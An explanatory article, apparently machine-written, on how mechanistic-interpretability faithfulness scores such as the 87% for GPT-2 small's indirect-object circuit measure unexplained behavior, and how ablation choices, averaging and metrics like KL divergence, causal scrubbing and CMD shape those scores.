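# How much of a model's behavior a mechanistic explanation may leave unexplained

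## What is being explained, and what counts as unexplained

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that examines a neural network's internal parts to learn how it computes its outputs. A neural network is a large mathematical function whose numerical settings, called weights, are set by training on data. Because no programmer designs the weights, the people who build a network can read every number in it and still not know how it works. A mechanistic explanation names the internal components that produce a behavior and describes, step by step, how they produce it.

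Mechanistic explanations are seldom complete. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, puts incompleteness first among the approach's limits, because an analysis may find one real causal pathway and miss others that contribute to the same behavior. How to interpret the shortfall depends on how it was measured and what the explanation was for.

### From prompt to token

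Most of this research concerns language models, and for years its test case has been the unfinished sentence "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". A competent reader continues with "Mary", and GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2019, usually does too.

The model first splits the prompt, the text it receives, into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers, which twelve layers revise in turn. Each layer has two kinds of component. Attention heads carry information from one position in the text to another, so a head at the last word can retrieve a name from the start of the sentence. Multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) transform the information at each position separately. Every component adds its output to a running sum, the residual stream, which later components take as input.

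After the last layer, the model converts the sum at the final position into one raw score, a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. A function named softmax then turns the logits $z$ into probabilities:

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a tutorial for the widely used software library TransformerLens, gives results for a close variant of the test sentence; in the variant, John gives away a bottle of milk. "Mary" gets a logit of 18.09, "the" gets 15.38 and "John" 15.35, which correspond to probabilities of 70.07%, 4.67% and 4.54%. The program that runs the model can then take the most probable token or draw one at random in proportion to the probabilities, which produces "Mary" in about seven runs out of ten.

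Chance enters only when a token is sampled. With the weights, input and arithmetic fixed, the logits are the same on every run, though real hardware does not always keep the arithmetic fixed. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) treats this as a defining oddity of the field, which studies deterministic functions and can repeat its experiments exactly. A biologist whose theory misses part of a neuron's response can attribute some of the error to the neuron's own variability, but someone explaining logits can't attribute error to randomness in the model.

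Partly for this reason, circuit research mostly measures logits and ignores the sampled token. The usual measure is the logit difference, which is the right answer's logit minus the logit of a chosen wrong answer. In the milk example, it is 18.09 − 15.35 = 2.74, which makes "Mary" about fifteen times as probable as "John". Adding a constant to every logit changes neither the probabilities nor the logit difference. Taking the difference also cancels much of what affects both names equally, such as whether the sentence calls for a name or a word like "the", and leaves the choice between Mary and John.

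### The circuit for indirect objects

Mary, as the recipient, is the indirect object of the sentence, and the task of naming her goes by the name indirect object identification. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, generated prompts for it from 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects. Over 100,000 of these, GPT-2 small scored the right name above the other one 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56. Wang and colleagues proposed that the model gets there in three steps:

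1. Identify the names so far (John, Mary, John).
2. Remove any name that occurs more than once (John).
3. Output the name that remains (Mary).

They matched each step to a class of attention heads. Duplicate Token Heads act at the second "John", attend to the first, and record its position. S-Inhibition Heads (S for subject) move that signal to the end of the prompt, where it reduces later heads' attention to "John". Name Mover Heads therefore attend mostly to "Mary" and raise the logit for that name. Of the four other classes, two help detect the repetition. Negative Name Mover Heads lower the correct answer's logit, and Backup Name Mover Heads take over the copying only when an experimenter disables the regular Name Mover Heads. The seven classes contain 26 of the model's 144 heads.

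These heads and the connections between them form a circuit: the subset of a network's components that, on the researchers' account, produces the behavior. To test the account, one runs the circuit alone. Deleting the rest of the network outright is not really an option, because later components always read *some* value from earlier ones. Researchers ablate the rest instead, which means replacing its signals with values that carry no useful information. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, review the replacements in use, of which three matter most:

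- Zero ablation sets the signal to zero. Zero is an arbitrary value, though, and later components may rely on the signal's usual average; Wang and colleagues got noisy results this way.
- Mean ablation substitutes the component's average over a reference set of prompts. This removes whatever varies across the set and keeps whatever is constant, such as the grammar of the template.
- Resample ablation substitutes the value the component took on one other prompt, typically a prompt of the same shape with different names.

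Wang and colleagues used mean ablation, taking the averages from prompts that contain three different names. Averages from the original prompts would have been a poor choice because they would still have carried the information that a name occurs twice, which the circuit has to detect.

The circuit recovers 87% of the full model's average logit difference when run alone in this way. The other 13% is residue, the part of the target behavior that the explanation does not reproduce.

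The target behavior must be defined before anyone can say how much of it is unexplained. It consists of a set of prompts and a measure, and changing either changes what there is to explain. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) ran GPT-2 small on 300 prompts of the same general form and found it right only 79.7% of the time. They used a stricter rule, under which the first word the model generated had to be the right name, so "the" was as much a failure as "John". Most of the failures came from prompts in which the object changing hands was "the keys". Of these 45 prompts, 42 failed, compared with 19 of the other 255. Across five random versions of the prompt set, the failure rate with keys stayed between 75% and 93.3%. A circuit that explains the choice between two names does not have to account for cases where the model produces neither, unless the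 target is the model's actual next word.

### Accuracy, faithfulness, understanding

Accuracy, faithfulness and understanding can each be taken as a measure of how good an explanation is, but they are different things. Accuracy compares an output with the correct answer. Faithfulness compares the explanation with the model, so the standard is the model's own output, right or wrong. Understanding is whether a person has grasped the explanation.

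How well a circuit performs this task is easy to confuse with whether it replicates what the model does, because GPT-2 small is nearly always right. A circuit that does the task well will therefore behave much like the model. Wang and colleagues themselves described faithfulness as the circuit's ability to do the task as well as the full network. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) distinguishes the two more sharply.

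The difference between doing a task well and matching the model appears when the prompts get harder. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) added the sentence "Mary was happy" to the prompt, so that both names occur twice and the three-step algorithm has no single name left to output. The full model's average logit difference dropped to 2.118, while the circuit's was 2.722. With another mention of Mary, the model's fell to 1.227 and the circuit's reached 3.174, more than two and a half times as high. The circuit does better than GPT-2 small on these sentences, but it is wrong as an account of how the model handles them. Nainani and colleagues traced the circuit's higher scores to the ablation procedure.

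*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) examines a prompt whose correct answer is "Sara". GPT-2 small prefers "Courtney", but the published circuit, run alone, prefers "Sara". The circuit gets the answer right where the model gets it wrong, so it cannot fully explain the model's behavior on this prompt. Whatever made the model prefer "Courtney" lies in the components outside the circuit. Zhang and colleagues found some of these components. Restoring them changed the signals that direct the S-Inhibition and Name Mover Heads, and the output became "Courtney".

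In tests by Zhang and colleagues, the published circuit agreed with the model on 99.5% of the prompts the model got right and on 15.2% of the prompts it got wrong. Errors are so rare (225 in one test set of 26,000 prompts) that the low agreement on them barely affects the average. Near-ties, which any small disturbance could flip, explain at most part of the gap on this task. When Zhang and colleagues compared errors with correct answers that the model preferred by equally thin margins, the gap shrank in some configurations but never closed. They also found a cause inside the network for most of the errors the circuit had failed to reproduce. Adding back 63 pairings of a head with a position in the text raised the share of reproduced errors from 14.2% to 75.1% and lowered agreement on correct answers by 0.41 percentage points, while random additions of the same size did less well.

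A researcher may still choose to explain only how the model succeeds. That is a legitimate project with a narrower target behavior, but its results do not support claims about why the model fails.

Understanding is separate from faithfulness. A complete copy of GPT-2 small would be perfectly faithful to the model but would teach nobody anything. Ayonrinde and Jaburi tie understanding to compression. In their view, someone understands a set of observations when they hold a shorter account from which they could reproduce the observations or predict new ones. They add that compression alone is not enough, since a zip file is shorter than the original but no easier to comprehend. Their companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), likewise requires a good explanation to help its listener comprehend the phenomenon, and *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) makes the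 quality of an explanation depend on the interpreter's goals and abilities. Unlike faithfulness, which a computer can score on its own, understanding cannot be scored without a reader.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. Behavioral faithfulness requires only the same outputs, while explanatory faithfulness also requires the intermediate steps to match the model's, because two different procedures can arrive at the same answer. The 87% is a behavioral score, and it overstates how much is explained. Wang and colleagues left every MLP running normally throughout their tests, and they list the effect of the MLPs among the things they do not understand. Knocking out every MLP after the first layer lowers the model's average logit difference from 3.56 to −1.1, which means it favors the wrong name. Part of what the circuit reproduces is therefore also unexplained, and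 behavioral faithfulness scores like this one do not measure that part.

### Four kinds of residue

That leaves the 13%. It might be a flaw in the explanation, in which case the researchers should keep looking. It might be an effect of the test, and then the test needs fixing. Or it might be something that no explanation could capture, and further searching would waste everyone's time. Residue can come from four places:

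- **Effects of the test:** ablation changes how the remaining components behave, and so creates a discrepancy that does not exist in the intact network.
- **Randomness:** the output varies between runs on the same input, and no explanation can predict the individual outcome.
- **Missing mechanism:** a process that one could describe produces part of the behavior, and the explanation omits it.
- **Incompressible detail:** the network fully causes this part of the behavior, but no description of it is much shorter than a list of cases, as may happen when a model has memorized individual answers.

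A score like 87% does not separate the effect of a missing mechanism from the effect of the test itself. On the prompts with repeated names, the test raised the circuit's score above the model's own. A missing mechanism can lower the score at the same time, so a circuit could match the model's average exactly even when both effects are present.

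## How circuit-faithfulness scores report the remainder

A faithfulness score depends on what researchers measure in the output, what they substitute for the removed components, what they count as zero, and how they average over prompts. Two explanations that each score 87% under different choices can leave very different behavior unexplained. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) observed in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, that researchers often define faithfulness ad hoc. Barez and colleagues were still proposing a common evaluation framework in late 2026.

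### Preference for the right answer

The indirect-object circuit's 87% comes from the simplest formula. Let $F(M)$ be the full model's logit difference, averaged over all prompts, and $F(C)$ the same average for the circuit run alone:

$$\text{logit difference recovered} = \frac{F(C)}{F(M)} = \frac{3.10}{3.56} = 87\%$$

The residue is the missing 0.46, a shortfall in the average preference for one name over the other.

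Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, tested GPT-2 small on sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which any two-digit number above 32 can complete. Their score was the total probability of the valid years minus that of the invalid ones, and the full model averaged 81.7%. To test their circuit, they fed the rest of the network the same sentence with a start year ending in 01, so that the components outside the circuit had no information about the 32. The average fell to 72.7%, which Hanna and colleagues report as 89.5% of the original (the rounded figures give 89.0%).

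They also measured how sharply the probabilities jump at the start year by subtracting the probability of the year just before it from that of the year just after. The full model scored 6.0% and the circuit 8%. The circuit therefore exceeds the model by about a third on this measure, although it falls about a tenth short on the other.

A plain ratio also assumes that a network with nothing useful left in it would score zero, which need not be true. Mueller and colleagues use a normalized score that subtracts the baseline:

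$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is the chosen measure, in their case the logit difference, and $\varnothing$ is the empty circuit, meaning the network with every component ablated. A score of 0 means the circuit does no better than the empty one, and 1 means it matches the model. Scores can also fall below 0 or above 1.

The residue, $1 - f$, is a share of the difference between the empty circuit's score and the model's, so it depends on the empty circuit's score. With the same shortfall of 0.46, the residue is 0.46/3.56, or 13%, if the empty circuit has no preference between the names. If the empty circuit still prefers the right name by 1.0, the residue is 0.46/2.56, or 18%. If the ablation inserts signals from a prompt with the names swapped, the empty circuit may prefer the wrong name by the full 3.56, which makes the residue 0.46/7.12, or 6%.

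### The whole distribution

KL divergence compares all the next-token probabilities at once. With $P$ for the model's distribution and $Q$ for the circuit's,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_i P(i)\,\ln\frac{P(i)}{Q(i)}$$

Under KL divergence, the residue is any change in the distribution, weighted by the model's own probabilities. In the milk example, the model gave "Mary" about 70% and "the" about 5%. A circuit could halve the probability of every token except "the", which would rise to about 52%. The ratio of "Mary" to "John" would be unchanged, so the circuit would recover 100% of the logit difference. But the KL divergence would be 0.55, and the most probable next word would be "the".

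KL divergence has no upper limit, so expressing it as a percentage requires a reference point. In *MechRL*, Khadka (2026) scored circuits by $1 - \mathrm{KL}/\mathrm{KL}_{\text{cut}}$, where $\mathrm{KL}_{\text{cut}}$ is the divergence after cutting every connection in the network. Khadka trained a program to prune GPT-2 small's roughly 32,000 connections down to a circuit. After brief further training on each of seven new behaviors, the program found circuits of 290 to 700 connections that scored between 89.2% and 99.5%. In a control test on these behaviors, random sets of connections the same size as the program's initial circuits scored zero.

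The choice of reference point strongly affects one of the field's best-known scores. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied L10H7 (layer 10, head 7), an attention head in GPT-2 small and one of the Negative Name Mover Heads in the indirect-object circuit. They proposed that its main role, on any text, is to discourage repetition. For example, after "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict "love" again. The head attends to the previous "love" and lowers that word's logit, which leaves more probability for "war".

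To see how much of the head this accounts for, McDougall and colleagues removed everything else it does. They kept its response only to the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was most strongly predicting at that point, and only the part of the response that lowered the same token's logit. They then measured the KL divergence from the model's normal output, averaged over a large sample of web text, and compared it with the divergence after mean-ablating the head's entire direct effect:

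$$1 - \frac{\overline{D}_{\text{copy suppression only}}}{\overline{D}_{\text{head ablated}}} = 76.9\%$$

The 76.9% is a percentage of one head's direct effect on the output. It excludes the head's effects through later components, though most of the head's effect on the model's loss is direct. The test also uses the head's actual attention strengths for the tokens it keeps, and McDougall and colleagues note that they do not explain exactly when, or how strongly, copy suppression occurs. An unrelated head may also score well above zero. When the researchers applied the same procedure to other late heads in GPT-2 small, many scored above 50%, although L10H7 scored highest.

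### The answer alone

Answer agreement discards nearly all of this detail. It is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the model give the same answer:

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x} \mathbf{1}\big[\text{answer}_C(x) = \text{answer}_M(x)\big]$$

This measure counts behavior as unexplained only when the answer changes. If the logit difference shrinks from 3.56 to 0.1, the answer is still the same name, which helps explain how the indirect-object circuit later scored about 99%.

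Researchers can score a proposed algorithm by agreement, just as they score a circuit. Mueller and colleagues tested whether language models add two-digit numbers by carrying the one. They ran the network on 17 + 25 but replaced the internal signal thought to represent the carry with its value from 30 + 47, which has no carry in the units column. Without the carry, the algorithm gives 32 instead of 42, so the network agrees with the algorithm if it also outputs 32. In Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, the best method for locating the carry reached 65% agreement at its best layer. The test left out every prompt that the model got wrong, so none of those errors count toward the unexplained 35%.

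### Loss recovered and causal scrubbing

Most circuit tests check which components matter. *Causal Scrubbing*, published in 2022 by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, also checks what each component computes. An explanation implies that certain swaps of component outputs should be harmless. For example, if a head only detects whether a sequence starts with an open parenthesis, then replacing its output with its output on any other sequence that starts the same way should not change the behavior being explained.

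One of the networks that Redwood Research tested is a small transformer that decides whether a string of parentheses is balanced. In the proposed explanation, two heads check that the string starts with an open parenthesis and has equal numbers of each kind, and a third head checks that no parenthesis closes before it opens. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Write the explanation as a diagram of features, and match each feature to a component of the network.
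2. Draw a reference string at random from the dataset.
3. Start at the output and work backward. For each component that the explanation matches to a feature, draw another string at random that has the same value of that feature.
4. Do not simply copy the component's signal from the new string. Go to that component's own inputs and repeat step 3 for each of them, with the new string as the reference, until you reach the start of the network.
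5. Wherever the explanation treats an input as unimportant, insert its value from a string drawn at random.
6. Compute the output from this patchwork, and score it against the correct answer for the original reference string.
7. Repeat with many reference strings and average.

The score is based on loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct answer. Redwood Research set 100% at the intact network's loss and 0% at its loss after randomly shuffling the correct answers among the strings:

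$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{shuffled}} - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{shuffled}} - L_{\text{model}}}$$

The version that explained how the two counting heads get their information scored 88%. The version that explained this for the third head instead scored 84%, and the version with all the claims scored 72%. The score falls because each added claim permits more swaps, and the full version combined up to 51 different strings in one run. An explanation with no specific claims permits no harmful swaps, so it would score 100% despite explaining nothing. A loss-recovered percentage is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much the explanation claims.

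The scale also makes poor performance look better than it is. In the 72% test, the scrubbed network's loss was 1.22, against 0.0003 for the intact one. About 26% of the strings are balanced, and always predicting that probability would give a loss of 0.57. The scrubbed network does worse than this constant guess but still recovers 72%, because the score is measured against shuffled answers, which produce a very high loss for a network that is nearly always certain.

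The other test case was induction, which means continuing a repeated pattern, such as predicting "B" after "A B … A". A simple textbook account of how a two-layer network does this recovered only 35%. Redwood Research then revised the account so that the head could compare three consecutive tokens instead of one, some information could take additional routes, and three first-layer heads were treated as special cases. The score rose to 86%. Because adding these describable steps removed most of the original remainder, that part was mechanism the first account had left out.

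An explanation can score high and still omit part of the mechanism. Suppose a network applies a rule of thumb and uses a second circuit to suppress the rule where it doesn't apply. On data where the rule always works, the second circuit only does harm, so scrubbing it out lowers the loss, which can offset increases from other gaps in the explanation. Causal scrubbing also can't distinguish two features that always occur together in the dataset. And because loss compares the output with the correct answer, it measures accuracy instead of faithfulness.

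Buck Shlegeris, who helped develop the method, later called it the most reasonable available measure of how much an explanation covers. Shlegeris also wrote that the group stopped working on interpretability partly because of the low scores, and that few others had adopted a test that makes explanations look bad.

### Published scores side by side

| What the explanation covers | Network | What replaces the removed signals | Measure | Score |
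|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of indirect object | GPT-2 small | Averages over prompts with three different names | Average logit difference, 3.10 of 3.56 | 87% |
| End year later than start year | GPT-2 small | Values from the same sentence with a start year ending in 01 | Average probability difference, 72.7% of 81.7% | 89.5% |
| Copy suppression in head L10H7 | GPT-2 small | Averages | KL divergence, relative to ablating the head's whole direct effect | 76.9% |
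| Seven behaviors, circuits found by a trained program | GPT-2 small | Values from altered prompts | KL divergence, relative to cutting every connection | 89.2–99.5% |
| Balanced parentheses | Small transformer | Values from strings that share the relevant feature, or random strings | Loss recovered | 72–88% |
| Induction | Two-layer, attention-only transformer | Values from texts that share the relevant feature, or random texts | Loss recovered | 35%, then 86% |

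The scores in the last column aren't directly comparable, because changing the ablation alone can move a score considerably, and the rows also differ in what 0% and 100% mean.

### Scoring circuits of every size

Any circuit will match the model if it is large enough, since the whole network counts as a circuit. To keep the choice of size from deciding the score, Mueller and colleagues have each method rank the network's connections by importance. They then build circuits at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, compute the normalized score $f$ for each, and take an area under or around the resulting curve. With $k$ for the fraction of connections kept:

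$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk \qquad\qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 \left|1 - f(C_k)\right| dk$$

CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is higher when circuits do the task well, and a circuit that outperforms the model raises it further. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, is 0 when circuits of every size match the model, so it counts outperforming the model as unexplained remainder, just as it does falling short. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which covers a competition based on the benchmark, recommends CMD when the goal is to explain everything the model does, including unwanted behavior. In *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025), an entry that combined several methods got the best result on both measures. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses CMD to compare methods on Llama 3.1.

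On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, a random ranking of connections gets a CMD of 0.75, and the best methods get 0.02 or 0.03. A score of 0.75 results if circuits recover nothing until they include the whole network. The faithfulness curve then stays at zero up to the 50% circuit and rises in a straight line to 1, so the area between the curve and 1 is 0.5 + 0.25.

The same arithmetic makes CMD a weak test of small circuits, which are the ones people hope to understand. Khadka's circuits contain about 1% to 2% of GPT-2 small's connections. If a method's circuits recovered none of the model's behavior with up to 2% of the connections, and all of it with 5% or more, the method would still get a CMD of about 0.03.

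*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects that CMD penalizes a method for correctly identifying components that work against the right answer, because the method will include them in its small circuits, which lowers $f$ and makes CMD worse. The objection is fair for small circuits, but in larger ones, leaving those components out would make the circuit overshoot, which would also make CMD worse.

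Mueller and colleagues also trained a network to contain a known circuit, so that they could check each method's ranking of connections against it. They measured the chance that a method ranks a connection in the circuit above one outside it, which should be about 0.5 for guessing. Ablating connections one at a time had given the best CMD on GPT-2 small, at 0.02, but it scored 0.28 on the known circuit, below the random ranking's 0.44. This may be partly because the method is slow and they ran it on fewer examples. Even so, a near-perfect faithfulness score on one network does little to guarantee that the same method will find the real circuit in another.

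### Errors that cancel

Logit difference recovered compares two averages, so errors in opposite directions disappear from it. Consider two prompts:

| | Full model | Circuit | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 4 | 6 | 150% |
| Prompt 2 | 4 | 2 | 50% |
| Average | 4 | 4 | 100% |

The circuit gets a perfect score even though it is off by 2 on each prompt, which is half the quantity it should explain. If the circuit's values were 9 and −1, the average would still be 4, but the circuit would give the wrong answer to the second prompt.

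Averaging the two percentages instead would not help here, and a few prompts with small logit differences can dominate the result. If the model's logit difference on a prompt is only 0.1, for example, a circuit that produces 0.5 scores 500%. The usual remedy is to take the absolute error on each prompt before averaging. CMD does not do this if $m$ is already an average over prompts, because its absolute value then applies to the average at each circuit size.

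McDougall and colleagues rescored their copy-suppression explanation using the change in the model's loss. Copy suppression accounted for 82% of the head's effect when they let increases and decreases offset each other, but 45% when they used the absolute size of each change. The gap is large because the head makes the prediction worse on almost as many tokens as it makes it better. The 45% is low partly because the head hardly matters in many cases; among the most extreme changes, the explanation captured 73.3% by the same absolute measure.

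The 87% for the indirect-object circuit has the same ambiguity. The circuit might fall 13% short on every prompt, it might match the model perfectly on most prompts and fail badly on a few, or large errors in opposite directions might cancel out.

### The worst prompts

KL divergence is never negative, so errors on different prompts can't cancel. But an average can still hide a small group of bad failures among many good matches. One way to find them is to look for the prompts on which a circuit does worst, as uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso did in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024).

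"Adversarial Circuit Evaluation" tested the indirect-object circuit, the greater-than circuit, and the docstring circuit, which comes from a four-layer network and predicts the next parameter name in a Python function's documentation. For each task, it ran all one million pairings of 1,000 prompts with 1,000 replacement prompts, which supplied values for the ablated signals. The table gives the KL divergence between the model's output and the circuit's.

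| Circuit | Mean | 99th percentile | Largest found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Indirect object | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |

Even the averages are high. A divergence of 5.15, in natural logarithms, means that the circuit gives the model's likely next tokens something like 1/170 of the probability the model gives them. On this test, the circuit that recovers 87% of the logit difference is a poor copy of the model's full output. The divergence is high partly because uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso let the replacement sentence mention a different object and place, whereas the original dataset changed only the names. The ablated components therefore carried more foreign information than usual.

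The pattern of failures is more informative than their size. For the indirect-object circuit, the worst cases often involved a kiss or a necklace, and uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suspect that parts of the model outside the circuit become active when the object is romantic. If so, the circuit omits part of the mechanism, and an average over ordinary objects would barely reflect the omission. For the docstring circuit, seven of the ten worst cases used the same replacement prompt, and the circuit predicted "file", a parameter name from that prompt.

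The greater-than circuit did much better. Even in its ten worst cases, its most probable answer matched the model's. The largest divergences occurred when the start year was very late in the century and the replacement year very early. Few completions are valid for a late year and nearly all are valid for an early one, so one would expect a large divergence.

"Worst" here means the worst in a sample. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculated how many independent samples are needed to put a reliable upper limit on a percentile. With 1,282 samples, for example, one can be 95% confident that the sample's 96th percentile is at least as high as the true 95th percentile. No sample size gives such a limit for the single worst prompt. Their dataset also contained only eight different objects.

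### Removing the same parts from both

All of these tests run the circuit on its own and compare it with the intact model, so they can miss a second mechanism that does the same job. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a model that contains two identical circuits and gives the right answer if either one works. A researcher who finds only one of them will measure perfect faithfulness, even though the explanation leaves out the other circuit.

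GPT-2 small does something similar. When Wang and colleagues disabled all three Name Mover Heads, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. They therefore added a completeness test: remove the same set of heads $K$ from the circuit and from the full model, and see whether the two still behave alike. The measure of failure is

$$\text{incompleteness} = \left|\,F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)\,\right|$$

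where $C \setminus K$ is the circuit without those heads and $M \setminus K$ is the model without them. In the example with two identical circuits, removing the one the researcher found leaves the explanation with nothing, while the model carries on as before.

Hanna and colleagues ran a related check by disabling their entire circuit in the full model. The probability difference fell from 81.7% to −36.6%, so the rest of the network could not do the task alone. This rules out a complete backup circuit but not a partial one, which would show up only when some of the heads are missing.

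A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, far too many to try. Wang and colleagues chose $K$ in three ways. They removed random sets of heads, and they removed whole classes, such as all the Name Mover Heads. In both cases the circuit and the model stayed close. They also ran a greedy search, which built up $K$ one head at a time to make the mismatch as large as possible. This produced mismatches of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. (That this equals the circuit's faithfulness score is a coincidence.)

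The search found sets that mix heads from different classes in the explanation. One consists of a Negative Name Mover Head, an Induction Head and two Previous Token Heads. Wang and colleagues could not say what such combinations reveal about the missing parts. The test shows that the circuit and the model respond differently to the same damage, but it does not locate the cause.

Wang and colleagues built a smaller circuit for comparison, and it provides the clearest evidence that faithfulness and completeness can diverge. It left out the Backup and Negative Name Mover Heads, along with some of the heads that detect repetition. Its average logit difference was within 0.1 of the model's, while the full 26-head circuit's was off by 0.46, so the smaller circuit was more faithful by this measure. This is probably because its omissions offset each other. Removing the two Negative Name Mover Heads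 from the full circuit raises its logit difference to 4.07, well above the model's, and leaving out heads that help can bring it back down. The smaller circuit failed the completeness tests that removed random heads or whole classes of heads, both of which the full circuit had passed. Under the greedy search, the two circuits failed by similar amounts.

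## Unexplained behavior created by the test itself

The test itself can account for some of the behavior a circuit appears to leave unexplained. The clearest sign is that a circuit's score changes when researchers change how they ablate the rest of the network. The circuit and the model stay the same, so the difference must come from the ablation method.

### Six choices behind one percentage

Miller and colleagues list six choices that together define an ablation:

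- **Granularity:** what counts as one component, such as a layer, an attention head or a single neuron.
- **Component type:** whether to replace a component's output for everything that reads it (a node), the signal between two particular components (an edge), or the signal along a whole path from input to output (a branch).
- **Value:** what to insert, such as zeros, an average, random noise or the value from another prompt.
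- **Token positions:** whether to ablate at every word or only where the explanation gives the component no role.
- **Direction:** whether to put altered signals into a normal run or normal signals into an altered run.
- **Set:** whether to ablate the circuit or everything outside it.

The seven earlier studies that Miller and colleagues compared each used a different combination of ablation choices, and changing the combination changed the indirect-object circuit's score. Wang and colleagues described the circuit as a set of connections between heads, but they got their 87% by ablating whole heads. Miller and colleagues ran the version of the test that most closely matches that description, ablating connections at the token positions the explanation specifies. The median score was well over 100%, meaning the circuit overshot the full model. Using values from other prompts instead of averages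 lowered the scores, and so did ablating at every token position.

Smaller details also affected the score, which rose steadily with the number of prompts used to compute the averages and was higher for sentences that name the giver before the recipient.

An ablation can also add false information. In another of their tests, the language model Pythia 2.8B has to say which of three sports an athlete plays. When every component is replaced by its average, the model is right about a third of the time, no better than guessing. When every component is replaced by its value for an athlete in a different sport, the model is never right, because the inserted signals point to the wrong answer. A circuit tested the second way has to outweigh those signals, and any failure to do so counts as residue.

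### Two ways to average

The 87% is a ratio of two averages. One could also compute a percentage for each prompt and average the percentages. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 5 and 1, and the circuit's are 4 and 2. The first method gives 3/3, or 100%, and the second gives (80% + 200%)/2, or 140%. Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores for the indirect-object circuit with the second method.

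The percentages for a few individual prompts reached tens of thousands of percent, and those for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points. Miller and colleagues concluded that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many single prompts.

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, give a more reassuring explanation of the extreme values. They searched for a separate circuit for each prompt and still found extreme values, so averaging across prompts could not be the cause. On one prompt, a circuit of 31 connections was 27% off, and some larger circuits were about 8,000% off. The worst percentages came from prompts on which the full model's preference barely changed between the normal and altered inputs. The raw gap between circuit and model tended to be smaller on those prompts than elsewhere, so the extreme values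 came from dividing by that small change.

Wu and colleagues also found that when the model's response is weak, its most important connections contribute much less than usual, while the many minor ones contribute about as much as usual. The minor connections, which a small circuit leaves out, therefore make up a larger share of the total. Wu and colleagues call the variation in scores largely benign. That is convincing for scores in the thousands of percent, but less so for the variation among more typical prompts, where the denominator may not be tiny.

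### When the right circuit depends on the ablation

Nobody knows a trained model's correct circuit in advance. Miller and colleagues therefore used Tracr, a tool that compiles a short program into the weights of a small network, so the algorithm is known.

One of these networks outputs, at each position in a string, the fraction of characters so far that are "x". A connection from the input to an attention head carries only one kind of useful information, the position of each character. Positions are the same in every string, so replacing the connection's signal with its value from another string changes nothing, and the connection can be left out of the circuit. Replacing the signal with zeros removes the position information and makes the network fail, so under this test the circuit has to include the connection.

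Earlier researchers had tested three automatic search methods against the zero-ablation circuit, even though the methods replaced signals with values from other strings. All three seemed to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues tested them against the circuit that fits this kind of replacement, all three recovered it perfectly.

The same ambiguity affects the indirect-object task. Under mean ablation, the averages still carry the information that a name should come next, so the circuit only has to determine which name. Zero ablation removes that information, so the circuit must also determine that a name is needed. Zero ablation may therefore leave more behavior unexplained only because it requires the circuit to compute more.

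### Altered inputs to the surviving parts

The remaining components compute as usual, but even with a well-chosen replacement, some of their inputs are abnormal because they come from another prompt, an average or zeros. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls this context distortion and tests whether it can make a worse circuit score higher than a better one.

They compared pairs of circuits of equal size, so that neither had an advantage from including more of the network. They gave each circuit a faithfulness score, based on KL divergence, on 100 prompts. On 100 other prompts, they measured how often the circuit gave the same answer as the intact model or, for the greater-than task, a valid year. They counted a pair as misranked if the circuit with the higher faithfulness score did worse on this second measure.

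The circuits came from four automatic search methods. ACDC ablates connections one at a time, EAP and EAP-IG estimate the same effects from gradients, and Edge-SP learns which connections to keep. The table shows the share of pairs misranked on four tasks in pretrained language models. In parentheses is the average loss in answer agreement among these pairs, in percentage points.

| Search method | Scored with values from other prompts | Scored with averages | Scored with zeros |
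|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% (1.8) | 23.1% (2.6) | 44.1% (4.1) |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% (1.1) | 46.2% (1.5) | 37.6% (1.4) |
| ACDC | 20.6% (0.9) | 25.2% (1.3) | 39.9% (1.4) |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% (2.0) | 18.8% (4.3) | 42.9% (11.8) |

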